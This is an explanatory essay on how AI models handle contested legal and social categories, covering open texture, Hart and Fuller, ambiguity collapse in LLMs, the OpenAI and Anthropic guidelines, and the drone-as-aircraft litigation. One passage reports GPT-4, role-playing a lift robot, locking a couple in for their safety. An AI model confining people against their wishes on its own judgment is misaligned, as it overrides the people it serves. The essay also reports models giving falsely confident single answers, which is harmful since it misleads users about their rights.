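# How AI systems should handle disputed legal and social categories

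## Why the boundaries of categories become disputed

A category is a named class, such as "aircraft" or "employee", that has rules or expectations attached to it. People usually agree on what belongs in a category, but they sometimes disagree over whether it covers a new or borderline kind of thing. This situation is called a contested extension below. People now bring such cases to artificial intelligence (AI) models, often while regulators and courts are still deciding them. What a model should say or do depends partly on why the boundary is in doubt.

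The outcome of a dispute over a label can determine which legal rules apply. If a small drone is an aircraft, aviation law applies to it, and a regulator can decide who may fly it and where. A crypto token is a digital asset that changes hands on a shared electronic ledger. If it is a security, the legal class that includes company shares and bonds, its issuer must generally register the offering with a financial regulator and give buyers information about it. A gig worker takes jobs one at a time through an app. If the worker is an employee, the company behind the app may owe them sick pay and a minimum wage, which it usually does not owe to the self-employed.

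### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann offered one explanation in 1945, when he introduced the term "open texture" in a symposium paper on verifiability. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor any fact about the world settles whether the word applies. Established use here includes deliberate attempts to define the word as well as ordinary talk.

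Waismann imagined a creature that looks, feels and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Established use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, because nobody who learned the word ever had to allow for such an animal. He made the same point about gold, even though chemists could define it by its spectrum. He imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but also emitted a new kind of radiation. Waismann granted that such things do not happen, but he thought the possibility was enough to show that we define a word in the directions we currently need and leave the others open.

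Shapiro and Roberts quote a real-world example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. The woman who produced the egg used to be the woman who carried the child, and usually she also raised it. Reproductive technology can divide these roles among three women, and it is then fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother, because the word developed when the question did not arise. Shapiro and Roberts conclude that open texture often comes to light this way, when something speakers took for granted about a word's normal use stops being true.

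In the disputes over drones, digital tokens and gig workers, a new technology or way of doing business separated features that used to occur together, and the meaning of the old word doesn't settle which of them mattered. Before these changes, aircraft that shared the sky with airliners nearly always had a pilot aboard. People who invested in a venture for profit typically got shares or a contract, which they could not spend inside a piece of software. Someone who worked long hours for one firm usually had fixed shifts and a supervisor. Speakers can respond by deciding the case one way or the other, letting the word take on two senses, or coining a new term such as "gestational mother". Some open texture is likely to remain whichever they choose.

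Not everyone accepts that open texture extends as far as Waismann thought. A widely held view, going back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, is that a natural-kind word such as "gold" refers to whatever shares a certain underlying nature, and that science will eventually find the boundary. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, and arguably their predecessors were talking about the same substance. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that classification depends on purpose. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. The objection has little force for "aircraft", "security" or "employee", because people created these categories for their own purposes and science cannot discover where their boundaries lie.

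### Vehicles in the park

Law runs into the same difficulty because legislators write in general words. The best-known example is from Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), in which a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes automobiles, but it is unclear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, held that a general word must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could neither communicate nor regulate anything. He called these the core of settled meaning. Around the core is a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances but lack others, and new inventions keep adding to them. Logic cannot settle whether a toy car counts as a vehicle under the rule, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding".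 Hart thought that such a decision could still be rational, and he took seriously the suggestion that its soundness depends on some idea of what the law ought to be.

According to Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Hart almost certainly took the example from *McBoyle v. United States*, a 1931 case in which the Supreme Court held that an airplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal law against moving stolen vehicles across state lines. Hart was arguing against the American legal realists. He believed some of them had looked at difficult appeals for so long that they underestimated how often rules give a clear result. Karl Llewellyn, one of the realists, conceded that litigated cases were no more typical of disputes in general than sleeping sickness is of normal life. Similarly, many people who ask whether they are employees plainly are, or plainly are not, and treating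 every such question as open would mislead them.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent at Harvard, challenged the core itself. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park, and other citizens, who thought it an eyesore, invoked the rule against vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order and is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is much less obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that easy cases are easy only because we already see roughly what a rule is for. A noisy car has to stay out whether the aim is quiet or pedestrian safety, so nobody stops to ask which.

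Fuller added the example of a law that fines people for sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting at three in the morning for a delayed train has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who freed the passenger and fined the man with the blanket would be unfaithful to the law, and he clearly thought not.

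Schauer finds the station the better example, because a truck on a pedestal has arguably stopped being a vehicle, whereas the passenger was asleep by any standard. He also thinks the truck example undermines part of Fuller's case, because it conflicts with the rule only if a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had proposed a bed of poppies as their memorial, nobody would have seen a conflict, so the rule's words must have some meaning before anyone considers its purpose. Schauer seems right about this, which leaves Fuller with the narrower but still valid point that what a word covers in everyday speech can differ from what a given rule ought to cover.

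Disputes also arise over whose usage of a word counts. Many courts start from ordinary meaning, which is what a word would convey to competent speakers, but lawyers are a community of speakers too. Schauer notes that "bailment" means little to non-lawyers, while "speech" and "contract" have both an everyday sense and a legal one. A drone might therefore be an aircraft under a safety statute, fall outside a tax on aircraft, and be called a "toy" in a shop.

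### Vague, ambiguous and essentially contested words

Vagueness also causes doubts about words, but it needs a different remedy from open texture. "Tall" is vague because height varies continuously, with no natural cut-off. A stipulation removes most of the trouble, such as Shapiro and Roberts's rule that a man is tall if he stands at least 1.835 metres. Waismann thought that more accurate rules could cure vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can write a rule for a case they have not imagined. Ben-Yami, in a 2025 article that traces Waismann's idea to Wittgenstein, objects that Waismann wrongly treated open texture as the possibility of vagueness and did not properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Because of the second objection, it is worth checking whether we simply know too little about a case before concluding that a word's meaning does not settle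 it.

Ambiguity is a different problem. "Bank" has two unrelated meanings, the side of a river and a place that holds money. If two people discover that they meant different ones, they have nothing left to argue about. Asking which meaning the speaker intended clears it up.

People can keep arguing over how to use some words even after they understand one another. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) compared two disputes about a picture. People who argue over whether the artist used oils or tempera normally agree on what those words mean, but people who argue over whether the picture is a work of art often disagree about the proper use of "work of art". No argument will settle that disagreement, although each side has respectable reasons. For Gallie, a concept of this kind must credit someone or something with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which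 people can rank differently by importance, and it must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. Those who use the concept must also know that others contest their use and have some grasp of the rival criteria.

Gallie illustrated this with an imagined championship that has no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters call it the true champions. Gallie argued that the teams are competing for the same title, and not confusedly playing different games, if they all learned the game from a common exemplar whose play they admire for different features. "Aircraft" does not meet his conditions, because nobody praises a machine by calling it an aircraft. A court can decide what counts as an aircraft within its own territory, but no court could settle for everyone what counts as art.

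### Disagreement when nobody disputes the facts

Disputes over ordinary words can also persist when both sides agree on the facts. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics*, discuss an argument that the philosopher Peter Ludlow heard on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the twentieth century's greatest athletes. Both sides knew how fast the horse was and which races he had won. One side applied "athlete" to animals and the other never did, so on Plunkett and Sundell's analysis each side's claim was true in its own sense of the word. The two sides disagreed about which sense "athlete" ought to have in that conversation.

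*Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) defines a metalinguistic negotiation as an exchange in which speakers appear to use a term in conflicting ways to put forward views about how people should use it. This differs from a dispute over what the term currently means, which a survey of usage might resolve.

These arguments can be worth having, because people act on labels. In an example from Plunkett and Sundell, two cooks agree on how their chili tastes but argue over whether it is "spicy", because if they decide it is, nobody will add more spice. The stakes are much higher with "torture". In a debate about the treatment of prisoners, a speaker who uses the word in a way that excludes waterboarding implies that waterboarding is, in the relevant sense, unproblematic.

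The dispute over gig work is partly of this kind. A company and a courier may agree about the hours, the pay and how the app assigns jobs, and still disagree about whether "employee" should cover that work. In court, their lawyers will argue about what the statute already means, and sometimes its meaning does settle the question. But if Hart was right, judges deciding cases in the penumbra must partly choose what the word covers.

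Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values, and that an account of value talk needs stronger commitments about the norms themselves. Plunkett and Sundell have mostly tried to show only that their analysis is plausible for a range of disputes, rarely that a particular dispute must fit it. They also accept that people may argue about the word because of a deeper disagreement, such as whether horses deserve that sort of honour. Whichever theory is right, more facts about the horse would not have settled the radio argument.

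### Who settles a legal category

Some participants in a legal dispute have the power to end it. A legislature can define a term in a statute, and that definition governs the statute even where it departs from everyday speech. Often the legislature leaves a key term open, as the US Congress did with "investment contract", which the Supreme Court later interpreted through the Howey test. An agency, the public body that administers a statute, can make detailed regulations where the legislature has given it that power. It can also publish guidance on what it thinks the law means, which shows how it will act but need not bind a court. It also chooses whom to pursue, as the US aviation regulator did when it sought to fine the drone pilot Raphael Pirker. Courts decide whether the words cover the facts of a particular case, often using tests that earlier judges developed, such as the employment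 tests that look at who controls the work. These powers apply only within a jurisdiction, meaning the country, state or other territory whose law governs the question. Statutes, valid regulations and, in many legal systems, the rulings of higher courts are binding authority there, which means later decision-makers must follow them.

### What people ask of a model

Someone who brings a disputed category to an AI model may want it to explain the dispute, predict a ruling, assign a label or act on one. A courier who asks why people disagree about the status of couriers wants an explanation, and a good one sets out the rival positions and what each side stands to gain or lose. A courier who is thinking of suing wants to know how a court would probably rule, which depends on the place, the date and the details of the work. An accountant who asks the model to sort a list of workers into "employee"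 and "contractor" needs a label for every worker, including those for whom the law is unsettled. A company may also give the payroll to an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. If the agent treats a courier as a contractor, the courier may go without sick pay long before any court considers the matter.

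## Why models give one answer where several are open, and what developers ask of them

A person who asks a chatbot whether a courier is an employee may get a plain yes or no, even in a country whose courts have not decided the question. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this "ambiguity collapse" in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. It occurs when a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, produces only one of a term's several legitimate readings, without the human deliberation that would normally decide between them.

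The definition excludes words such as "bank" when context shows which meaning is intended. It covers vagueness as well as ambiguity, because the two often occur together. "Harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even after a reader settles on emotional harm, it may be unclear whether a particular insult qualifies, and a one-word answer hides both kinds of doubt.

### How a model's choice differs from a court's

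Courts, teachers and employers also have to choose one reading of a disputed word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. A model is cheap to use and always available, so people bring many kinds of questions to the same system, and any pattern in its answers affects all of them. People may also be quicker to treat its answer as final because the prose is polished and confident, whereas they would think over or argue with a colleague's answer. And institutions usually choose by a recognisable procedure, in which a named person gives reasons that others can appeal or criticise.

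The paper makes its point about finality tentatively, and how much people defer to a chatbot surely varies with the person and the question. The chatbot's lack of procedure matters most for legal categories. A courier who loses in an employment tribunal gets reasons and can usually appeal. If a chatbot tells the same courier that they are self-employed, that isn't a legal ruling, and the courier can still sue. But a courier who believes the chatbot may never sue, and the answer then has much the same effect as a ruling that can't be appealed.

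### What can go wrong

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe nine risks, which can overlap. At the level of process, people lose something when they don't work out a meaning themselves. "Deliberative closure" is the loss of a person's own reasoning. Their example is museums that have piloted chatbots to answer questions about artworks, which visitors might otherwise have interpreted for themselves. "Pedagogical erosion" is the loss of the skill of interpretation. A Khan Academy tutoring chatbot, speaking as Jay Gatsby, explained the green light in *The Great Gatsby* as his yearning for the past and hope of reuniting with Daisy, as if the symbol had a single meaning for students to learn. In "displacement of interpretive authority", the power to settle a meaning passes from publicly accountable people to the companies that build and deploy models. Reporters found that Grok 4, a model from Elon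 Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on divisive political topics. There is a similar concern about judges who consult chatbots on the meaning of a statute's words.

The answer itself misleads in two ways. "Epistemic narrowing" means that the user no longer sees the other readings, or no longer sees that the case is borderline. The clearest legal example, the US tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant, is older than LLMs. It asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". Taxpayers with unusual facts have to fit them into the template, and some may learn only later that courts disagree with the result. An Iowa school district that screened its library with ChatGPT likewise no longer saw which books were borderline. "Normative smuggling" means that the model's criteria replace the user's while appearing neutral. A hiring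 manager who asks for the most "qualified" candidate might care about productivity, leadership or teamwork, but the model may name a winner without saying which criterion it used.

Many small choices by models add up to four effects across the ecosystem. "Interpretive lock-in" happens when an early reading becomes the default. If social scientists use an LLM to label posts as "toxic", its reading enters the dataset, and later researchers treat the labels as ground truth. In a "monoculture", many systems settle on the same reading. For instance, LLMs asked to name prominent figures in various fields converge on the same small set of names across languages. "Breakdown of shared meaning" happens when models give different groups different readings of a word such as "equality", so people think they agree when they mean different things. "Diminished tolerance for ambiguity" happens when society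 becomes less able to live with open questions. This last claim rests on an analogy with heavy users of satellite navigation, who form weaker spatial memories when they find their own way.

The evidence for these risks is uneven. The paper is conceptual, and some of its examples concern a single product or a technology that predates LLMs. Monoculture also requires models to agree, while the breakdown of shared meaning requires them to differ. Both could happen with different words, but it would be odd to expect both from the same word in the same community.

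For disputed legal categories, lock-in seems the most serious risk. If most payroll companies used the same model to sort workers, and it classified couriers as contractors, then contracts, tax forms and job advertisements would follow its label. A regulator who looked at industry practice a few years later would find near-unanimity that no court or legislature had chosen. Courts face a similar risk because precedent constrains later judges, but they can limit it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that some judges decide only the dispute in front of them, and that courts can decline a case that has come too early. A model could do something similar by answering only the user's question and leaving the general one open.

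### Where the pressure comes from

Gur-Arieh and colleagues trace ambiguity collapse to design choices, starting with training. Developers score candidate answers and adjust the model towards those that score well. If confident answers score higher than hedged ones, the model learns to sound confident even about open questions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest using collections of ambiguous questions, such as AmbigQA and CLAMBER, to teach models to recognise several readings and either set them out or ask which one the user means. Developers could also change the scoring so that hedging or declining to answer sometimes scores highest.

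Better training will not help much if the surrounding software accepts only one label. Content-moderation systems have the model label a post as hate speech or not, and hiring tools have it label a candidate as qualified or not. The paper describes one alternative, in which the model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If its verdicts differ, the system marks the case as borderline and sends it back to the people who wrote the policy. They then learn that their text needs work, which a single confident label would not show them. However, the method would miss cases where the model gives the same answer to every paraphrase but is still taking one side of an unresolved dispute.

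Chat interfaces also push models toward a single answer by encouraging people to ask one question and accept one reply. One proposal is to show several readings side by side, with a short reason for each, or to add a control that switches between a best guess and the alternatives.

The last pressure toward a single answer is that every request leaves details out. A request to an image generator for "a woman in a kitchen" doesn't specify her age, race or clothes, but the picture must show them, so the model fills them in from conventions in its training data. A question about a courier's employment status usually omits details too, such as the country, the date and who sets the hours. Unlike an image generator, a text model can leave these details open and write that the answer depends on them.

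The authors sketch these remedies but have not tested them. Some would also be tiresome if developers applied them everywhere. For example, a user who asks whether a salaried nurse is an employee does not need four theories of employment.

### When a single reading is justified

Gur-Arieh and colleagues concede that models often have to choose one reading to be useful, and they worry about ambiguity collapse only when it leads to one of the harms they list. In one of their examples, a parent asks whether a film is "appropriate" for a child. The word is open to argument, but the parent probably wants a recommendation, perhaps with a line about the frightening parts.

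There is also a case for every model reading a word the same way. People in the same position should get the same treatment, and a courier's prospects should not depend on how they phrased a question or on random variation in a model's output. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) apply this concern for consistency to the written principles that developers use to train models, rather than to users' questions. They note that several institutions limit arbitrary readings of the law in the United States, including binding precedent, agency regulations, the priority of federal law over conflicting state law, and the courts' power to strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide behaviour. They accept that vagueness is sometimes a sensible trade-off, because a broad standard adapts better to an uncertain future, but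 they think it carries more risk in AI training, which has no comparable institutions to guard against misreading.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that agreement among models could be worse than disagreement, because it would create the illusion that only one reading was ever correct. On many questions, though, a model can satisfy both concerns by treating people alike without inventing a ruling. For example, it can tell every courier in the same position that the courts have not decided whether they are employees, and explain which facts count for and against that status. Once a court or legislature with authority has chosen a reading, the argument for applying it uniformly becomes much stronger, because someone accountable made the choice. The two concerns conflict only when a task requires a label that nobody with authority has supplied.

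### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a published description of how it intends them to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that models need to understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Those situations often include disputes over what a category covers.

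OpenAI organised the new version of its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants. For the courier, these values favour an answer that states the doubt, uses what the courier has already said about the job, and helps them decide whether to see a lawyer.

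The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since replaced, gave more detail on some of these points. It told models to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". Its ways to reduce the damage from mistakes included expressing uncertainty and giving people the information they need to make their own decisions. It also treated political neutrality as a default that has to coexist with helping users explore ideas freely. For legal questions, the February 2025 version had a rule titled "Provide information without giving regulated advice", according to the commentary *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*.

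These older texts are still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's general approach. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the versions line by line and judged the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old. But the wording changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises. The clarification could help a model answer a courier who writes, "Since I'm an employee, how much holiday am I owed?" But a disputed premise is hard to classify as false or unsupported, because it may have good legal support and still turn out to be wrong.

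The line between information and regulated advice is also hard to draw when the dispute is over a category. A model that explains that two courts have disagreed about whether couriers are employees is clearly giving information. If it tells a particular courier that they are an employee, based on their contract, that looks much more like legal advice, though it may be exactly what the courier asked for. A rule against regulated advice discourages the model from classifying the courier, but leaves unclear how far it should go in applying the rival tests to the courier's facts.

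OpenAI's October 2025 version leaves a similar gap on local law. Its strictest rules, which neither users nor developers can override, include avoiding behaviour that could violate laws. OpenAI also allows changes to a model's behaviour for legal compliance and promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. These provisions cover the law that constrains OpenAI and its models, but not which country's definition of "employee" a model should use in an answer, or what it should assume while that country's courts are divided.

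In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI acknowledged some of these limits. It discussed the ambiguity that arises in applying the Spec and explained that it did not want to adjudicate morality broadly. Worked examples could fill part of the gap, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones have overdetermined answers, with several considerations all pointing the same way, and so fail to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Disputed legal categories are difficult because the considerations conflict, so an example about an obviously salaried worker would teach a model little about couriers, whose employment status is contested.

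### What Anthropic asks for

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a new constitution for them on 21 January 2026. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company had moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, and that it uses the constitution directly in training, for example to produce synthetic data and rank responses. The constitution does not fit some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses.

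Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to give balanced information on genuinely contested questions and, by default, to keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. It also warns against false balance and asks Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Claude should express as much confidence as it has grounds for, and ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On subjects such as law and medicine, Anthropic prefers frank advice suited to the person's situation over defensive caution. An answer that only told the courier to consult a lawyer would fall short.

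These instructions suit disputed categories fairly well, but they depend on recognising that a category is disputed. "Genuinely contested" is easy to apply to abortion, but harder to apply to the status of couriers in a country where one appeal court has ruled and another case is pending. Political divisiveness is a poor guide in such cases, because the law may be unsettled on a question that few people protest about, such as how to classify a digital token, and may have been clear for decades on one that draws large protests.

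Anthropic also tells Claude not to help operators, the businesses that deploy it in their products, act illegally against users, even when instructed to. Suppose a delivery company tells Claude to inform couriers that they have no right to sick pay. If a court has ruled that they do, following the instruction would mislead them about their rights. If the question is still before the courts, nobody can yet say whether the company is breaking the law, so the ban on illegal acts gives Claude little guidance. Anthropic's honesty standards are more useful here. Claude could say that the company regards its couriers as self-employed, without presenting that view as settled law.

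### Rules that need interpreting too

Words such as "contested", "harm" and "balanced" also have open texture, so instructions that use them need some interpretation themselves. Anthropic recognises this and asks Claude to resolve doubts about the constitution by choosing the reading that makes the document most coherent as a whole, though people can disagree about which reading that is.

An exchange with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, shows how much can depend on such a choice. At the request of He and colleagues, the model played a robot that operated a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. The robot was told that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown then entered the lift and insisted on going to the lobby.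 GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety, but later released them, reasoning that further confinement would do more harm than good. The First Law could support either decision, depending on what counts as harm and over what period.

He and colleagues then measured how often models disagree about such rules. They were interested in Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and then a model judges which of two answers fits a principle better. They took 56 principles from an earlier Anthropic constitution, a list of short instructions, and rewrote each as a requirement for a response. Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each judged whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule.

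For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, this happened in more than 85% of conversations. One required a response to clearly recognise a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other required it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

The researchers also used a finer measure, Shannon entropy. For a given conversation, let p(y) be the share of judges who return verdict y. The entropy is −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible verdicts. It is zero when all five judges agree. With logarithms to base 2, a split of four to one gives about 0.72, and a split of three to two gives about 0.97, close to the maximum of 1 for a yes-or-no question.

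The researchers tested the five rules with the highest average entropy on 5,000 conversations. In one condition, the judges got no guidance on interpretation. In each of twelve others, all the judges got the same strategy, which the researchers had adapted from legal practice. The "narrow" strategy resembles textualism, which interprets a rule by its words, and the "broad" one resembles purposivism, which interprets it by its aim. Under the rule against vehicles in the park, a narrow reader would probably exclude Fuller's memorial truck and a broad reader would probably admit it.

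On all five rules, judges without guidance disagreed the most or nearly the most, as measured by entropy, so shared instructions on how to read a rule tended to reduce disagreement. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit. Across all 56 rules, the judges' unguided verdicts tended to favour broad readings, although for a few rules most of them favoured narrow ones.

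He and colleagues argue that limiting the permitted strategies should reduce entropy because it leaves fewer interpretations to draw from. Entropy did fall on average in their results, but it doesn't have to. If nine strategies out of ten lead to "complies" and one leads to "violates", the entropy is about 0.47 bits. If a developer then allows only two strategies, one from each side, the entropy rises to 1 bit. A developer who wants consistent readings therefore has to check which strategies agree, rather than just allow fewer of them.

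The headline percentages also need some care, because one dissenter among five judges counts as disagreement, and a weak judge's mistake is counted the same way as a reasonable difference of opinion. Some of the disagreement may be about whether a rule applies at all. For example, a reply about a spreadsheet formula has no reason to mention equality, and one judge might count this as compliance while another counts it as a failure. The judges were fairly small models from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles with a long document that explains its reasons.

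Gur-Arieh and colleagues interpret the same experiment differently. They think the judges split over the rule about humanity's benefit because reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, and they criticise He and colleagues for treating the disagreement as noise. The experiment had no human panel or answer key to separate a defensible minority reading from an error, so it cannot show how much of the disagreement is noise. Either way, two models could both follow an instruction to be balanced on contested questions and still behave differently, because they may treat different questions as contested. To determine which questions are contested, a model needs evidence from outside the instruction.

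### Signs that a dispute is live

When the meaning of a legal category is open, most of the evidence is public. Conflicting rulings are the clearest sign, if the courts belong to the same legal system and considered similar facts under the same law. Suppose two appeal courts in one country disagree about whether an electric scooter is a "motor vehicle" that needs insurance. The question is open for the country as a whole, although it may be settled for now within each court's region. A contrary ruling from another country does not make a settled question open at home.

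A pending appeal means that a higher court may change the answer. During the appeal, the existing ruling usually stands, and in many systems it still binds lower courts unless a judge orders otherwise. Almost any losing party can appeal, so an appeal is stronger evidence that the answer may change when a supreme court that chooses its cases has agreed to hear it.

A pending bill is weaker evidence that the law is uncertain, and people easily misread it. Legislators often introduce a bill because the law is clear and they dislike it. For example, a proposal to exempt scooters from compulsory insurance suggests that its sponsors believe scooters now need insurance. Many bills also never pass. The model should mention a bill that might affect the user's plans, but it should not describe the current rule as uncertain because of it.

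An agency's reversal shows that its officials have found more than one reading of the same statute tenable. The correct reading is most in doubt when the agency has only replaced one piece of guidance with another. A new regulation, if valid, may have ended the dispute.

Strong feelings, petitions and critical articles do not by themselves make a settled legal question open. In *Nix v. Hedden* (1893), the US Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables under a tariff law, although botanists class them as fruit. Botanists could disagree with the ruling, but importers still had to pay the duty. Likewise, when many people consider a rule unjust, a model can report their objections, and should if the user asks about them, but it should also be clear about what the law currently requires.

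In an imagined country, opponents of a supreme court ruling on electric scooters have responded with a bill. If a rider there asks whether they need insurance, a good answer would state the current rule first: "Yes, you need insurance. The supreme court held in 2024 that an electric scooter is a motor vehicle under the insurance act. A bill now in parliament would exempt scooters, but it has not passed."

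## Whose decision counts: drones as aircraft

In the United States, an administrative judge, a safety board, two panels of a federal appeals court and Congress have all considered some version of the question of whether a small drone is an aircraft, and they did not all agree. Anyone answering that question today, including an AI model, needs to know which of those decisions still count and for what purposes.

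### The flight over the University of Virginia

On 17 October 2011, the Swiss drone pilot Raphael Pirker flew a radio-controlled flying wing around the University of Virginia. A company was paying him for aerial photographs and video of the campus and its medical centre. The machine, a Ritewing Zephyr, weighed about four and a half pounds and cost about $130. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, alleged that he flew it through a tunnel with moving vehicles, under a crane, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a pavement, who had to dodge. In June 2013 the agency ordered him to pay a $10,000 penalty under a regulation that forbids operating an aircraft in a careless or reckless way that endangers life or property.

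Pirker moved to dismiss the case before any hearing on the facts. He argued that the regulation governed aircraft, that he had flown a model aircraft, and that the FAA had no binding rule for model aircraft. For that motion, both sides took the FAA's allegations as true, so the dispute was over whether his drone counted as an "aircraft" under the regulation.

The first decision came in March 2014 from Patrick Geraghty, an administrative law judge at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that hears appeals against such penalties. In *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), he ruled for Pirker. Geraghty reasoned that if every device used for flight were an aircraft, the FAA could pursue someone for throwing a paper plane or a toy balsa glider, an argument he called "risible".

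Geraghty also looked at how the FAA had behaved. It had never required model flyers to get the registration and airworthiness certificates that aircraft need. In 1981 it had published a circular asking them to follow safety standards voluntarily, which made little sense if mandatory rules already applied. A 2007 policy notice exempted hobbyists but classed a model aircraft flown for business as an "unmanned aircraft system" that needed a special certificate, so the same flying wing changed class if someone paid for the pictures. Geraghty held that the notice could not bind Pirker, because policy statements do not bind the public and the FAA had not followed the procedure for making a regulation. He also noted that the complaint alleged payment, which would have been unnecessary if every model aircraft had always been an aircraft.

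The FAA appealed to the full NTSB, which reversed the judge that November. In *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014), the board relied mainly on the text of the statute and the FAA's regulation. Congress had defined an aircraft as any "contrivance" invented, used or designed for flying, and the regulation covered any device used or intended for flight. The board concluded that an aircraft is any "device" "used for flight in the air", large or small, with or without a pilot aboard. It admitted that this definition was broad but thought it was clear. Pirker had argued that people "use" an aircraft only when it carries them. The board answered that someone who flies a drone for photographs or for fun is also using it for flight.

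The original 1958 definition covered contrivances "now known or hereafter invented". Congress was trying to deal with open texture in advance by writing a definition wide enough for machines nobody had yet imagined. Armed forces had flown radio-controlled target aircraft from the 1930s, so the board was not quite right to describe the drones of 1958 as largely science fiction. If anything, this history supports the board's conclusion, because Congress could have excluded pilotless machines and did not.

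The board never answered the paper-plane argument directly. Under the rule on reckless flying, the easy answer is that a paper plane hardly ever endangers anyone. That answer works less well for other duties, such as a separate statute's requirement that owners register an aircraft before anyone operates it. The board's definition of aircraft was so wide that hobbyists had arguably been breaking that law for decades and were relying on the FAA not to enforce it.

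The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly, but he settled instead. According to AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015), he paid $1,100 and admitted no violation. A model's output is therefore wrong if it states that a court found Pirker guilty of reckless flying, because no court reviewed the case and nobody ruled on how he flew.

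### Hobbyists, registration and Part 107

In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012, Congress had barred the FAA from making "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" flown strictly for recreation, as long as the flyer met conditions such as following a community organisation's safety guidelines and giving way to piloted aircraft. The Act also defined a model aircraft as an unmanned aircraft flown for hobby or recreational purposes, and an unmanned aircraft as a kind of aircraft. Hobby drones were therefore legally aircraft but exempt from most of the rules. Neither Geraghty nor the board had needed to consider that combination.

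In December 2015 the FAA nevertheless told all owners of small drones, including hobbyists, to register. They had to pay $5 and mark the drone with a number, or risk up to three years in prison. John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the rule without a lawyer. The FAA argued that the old registration statute had always covered model aircraft and that it was merely ending its leniency. In *Taylor v. Huerta* (2017), Judge Brett Kavanaugh disagreed because the rule imposed new duties, fees and penalties on people who previously had no obligations to the FAA. He held it unlawful as applied to model aircraft.

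Soon afterwards, *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, from the Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, noted that the FAA's website still encouraged all drone operators to register. But once the ruling took effect, the correct answer to a hobbyist who asked whether registration was compulsory was no. Congress restored the requirement that December, which made the correct answer yes again.

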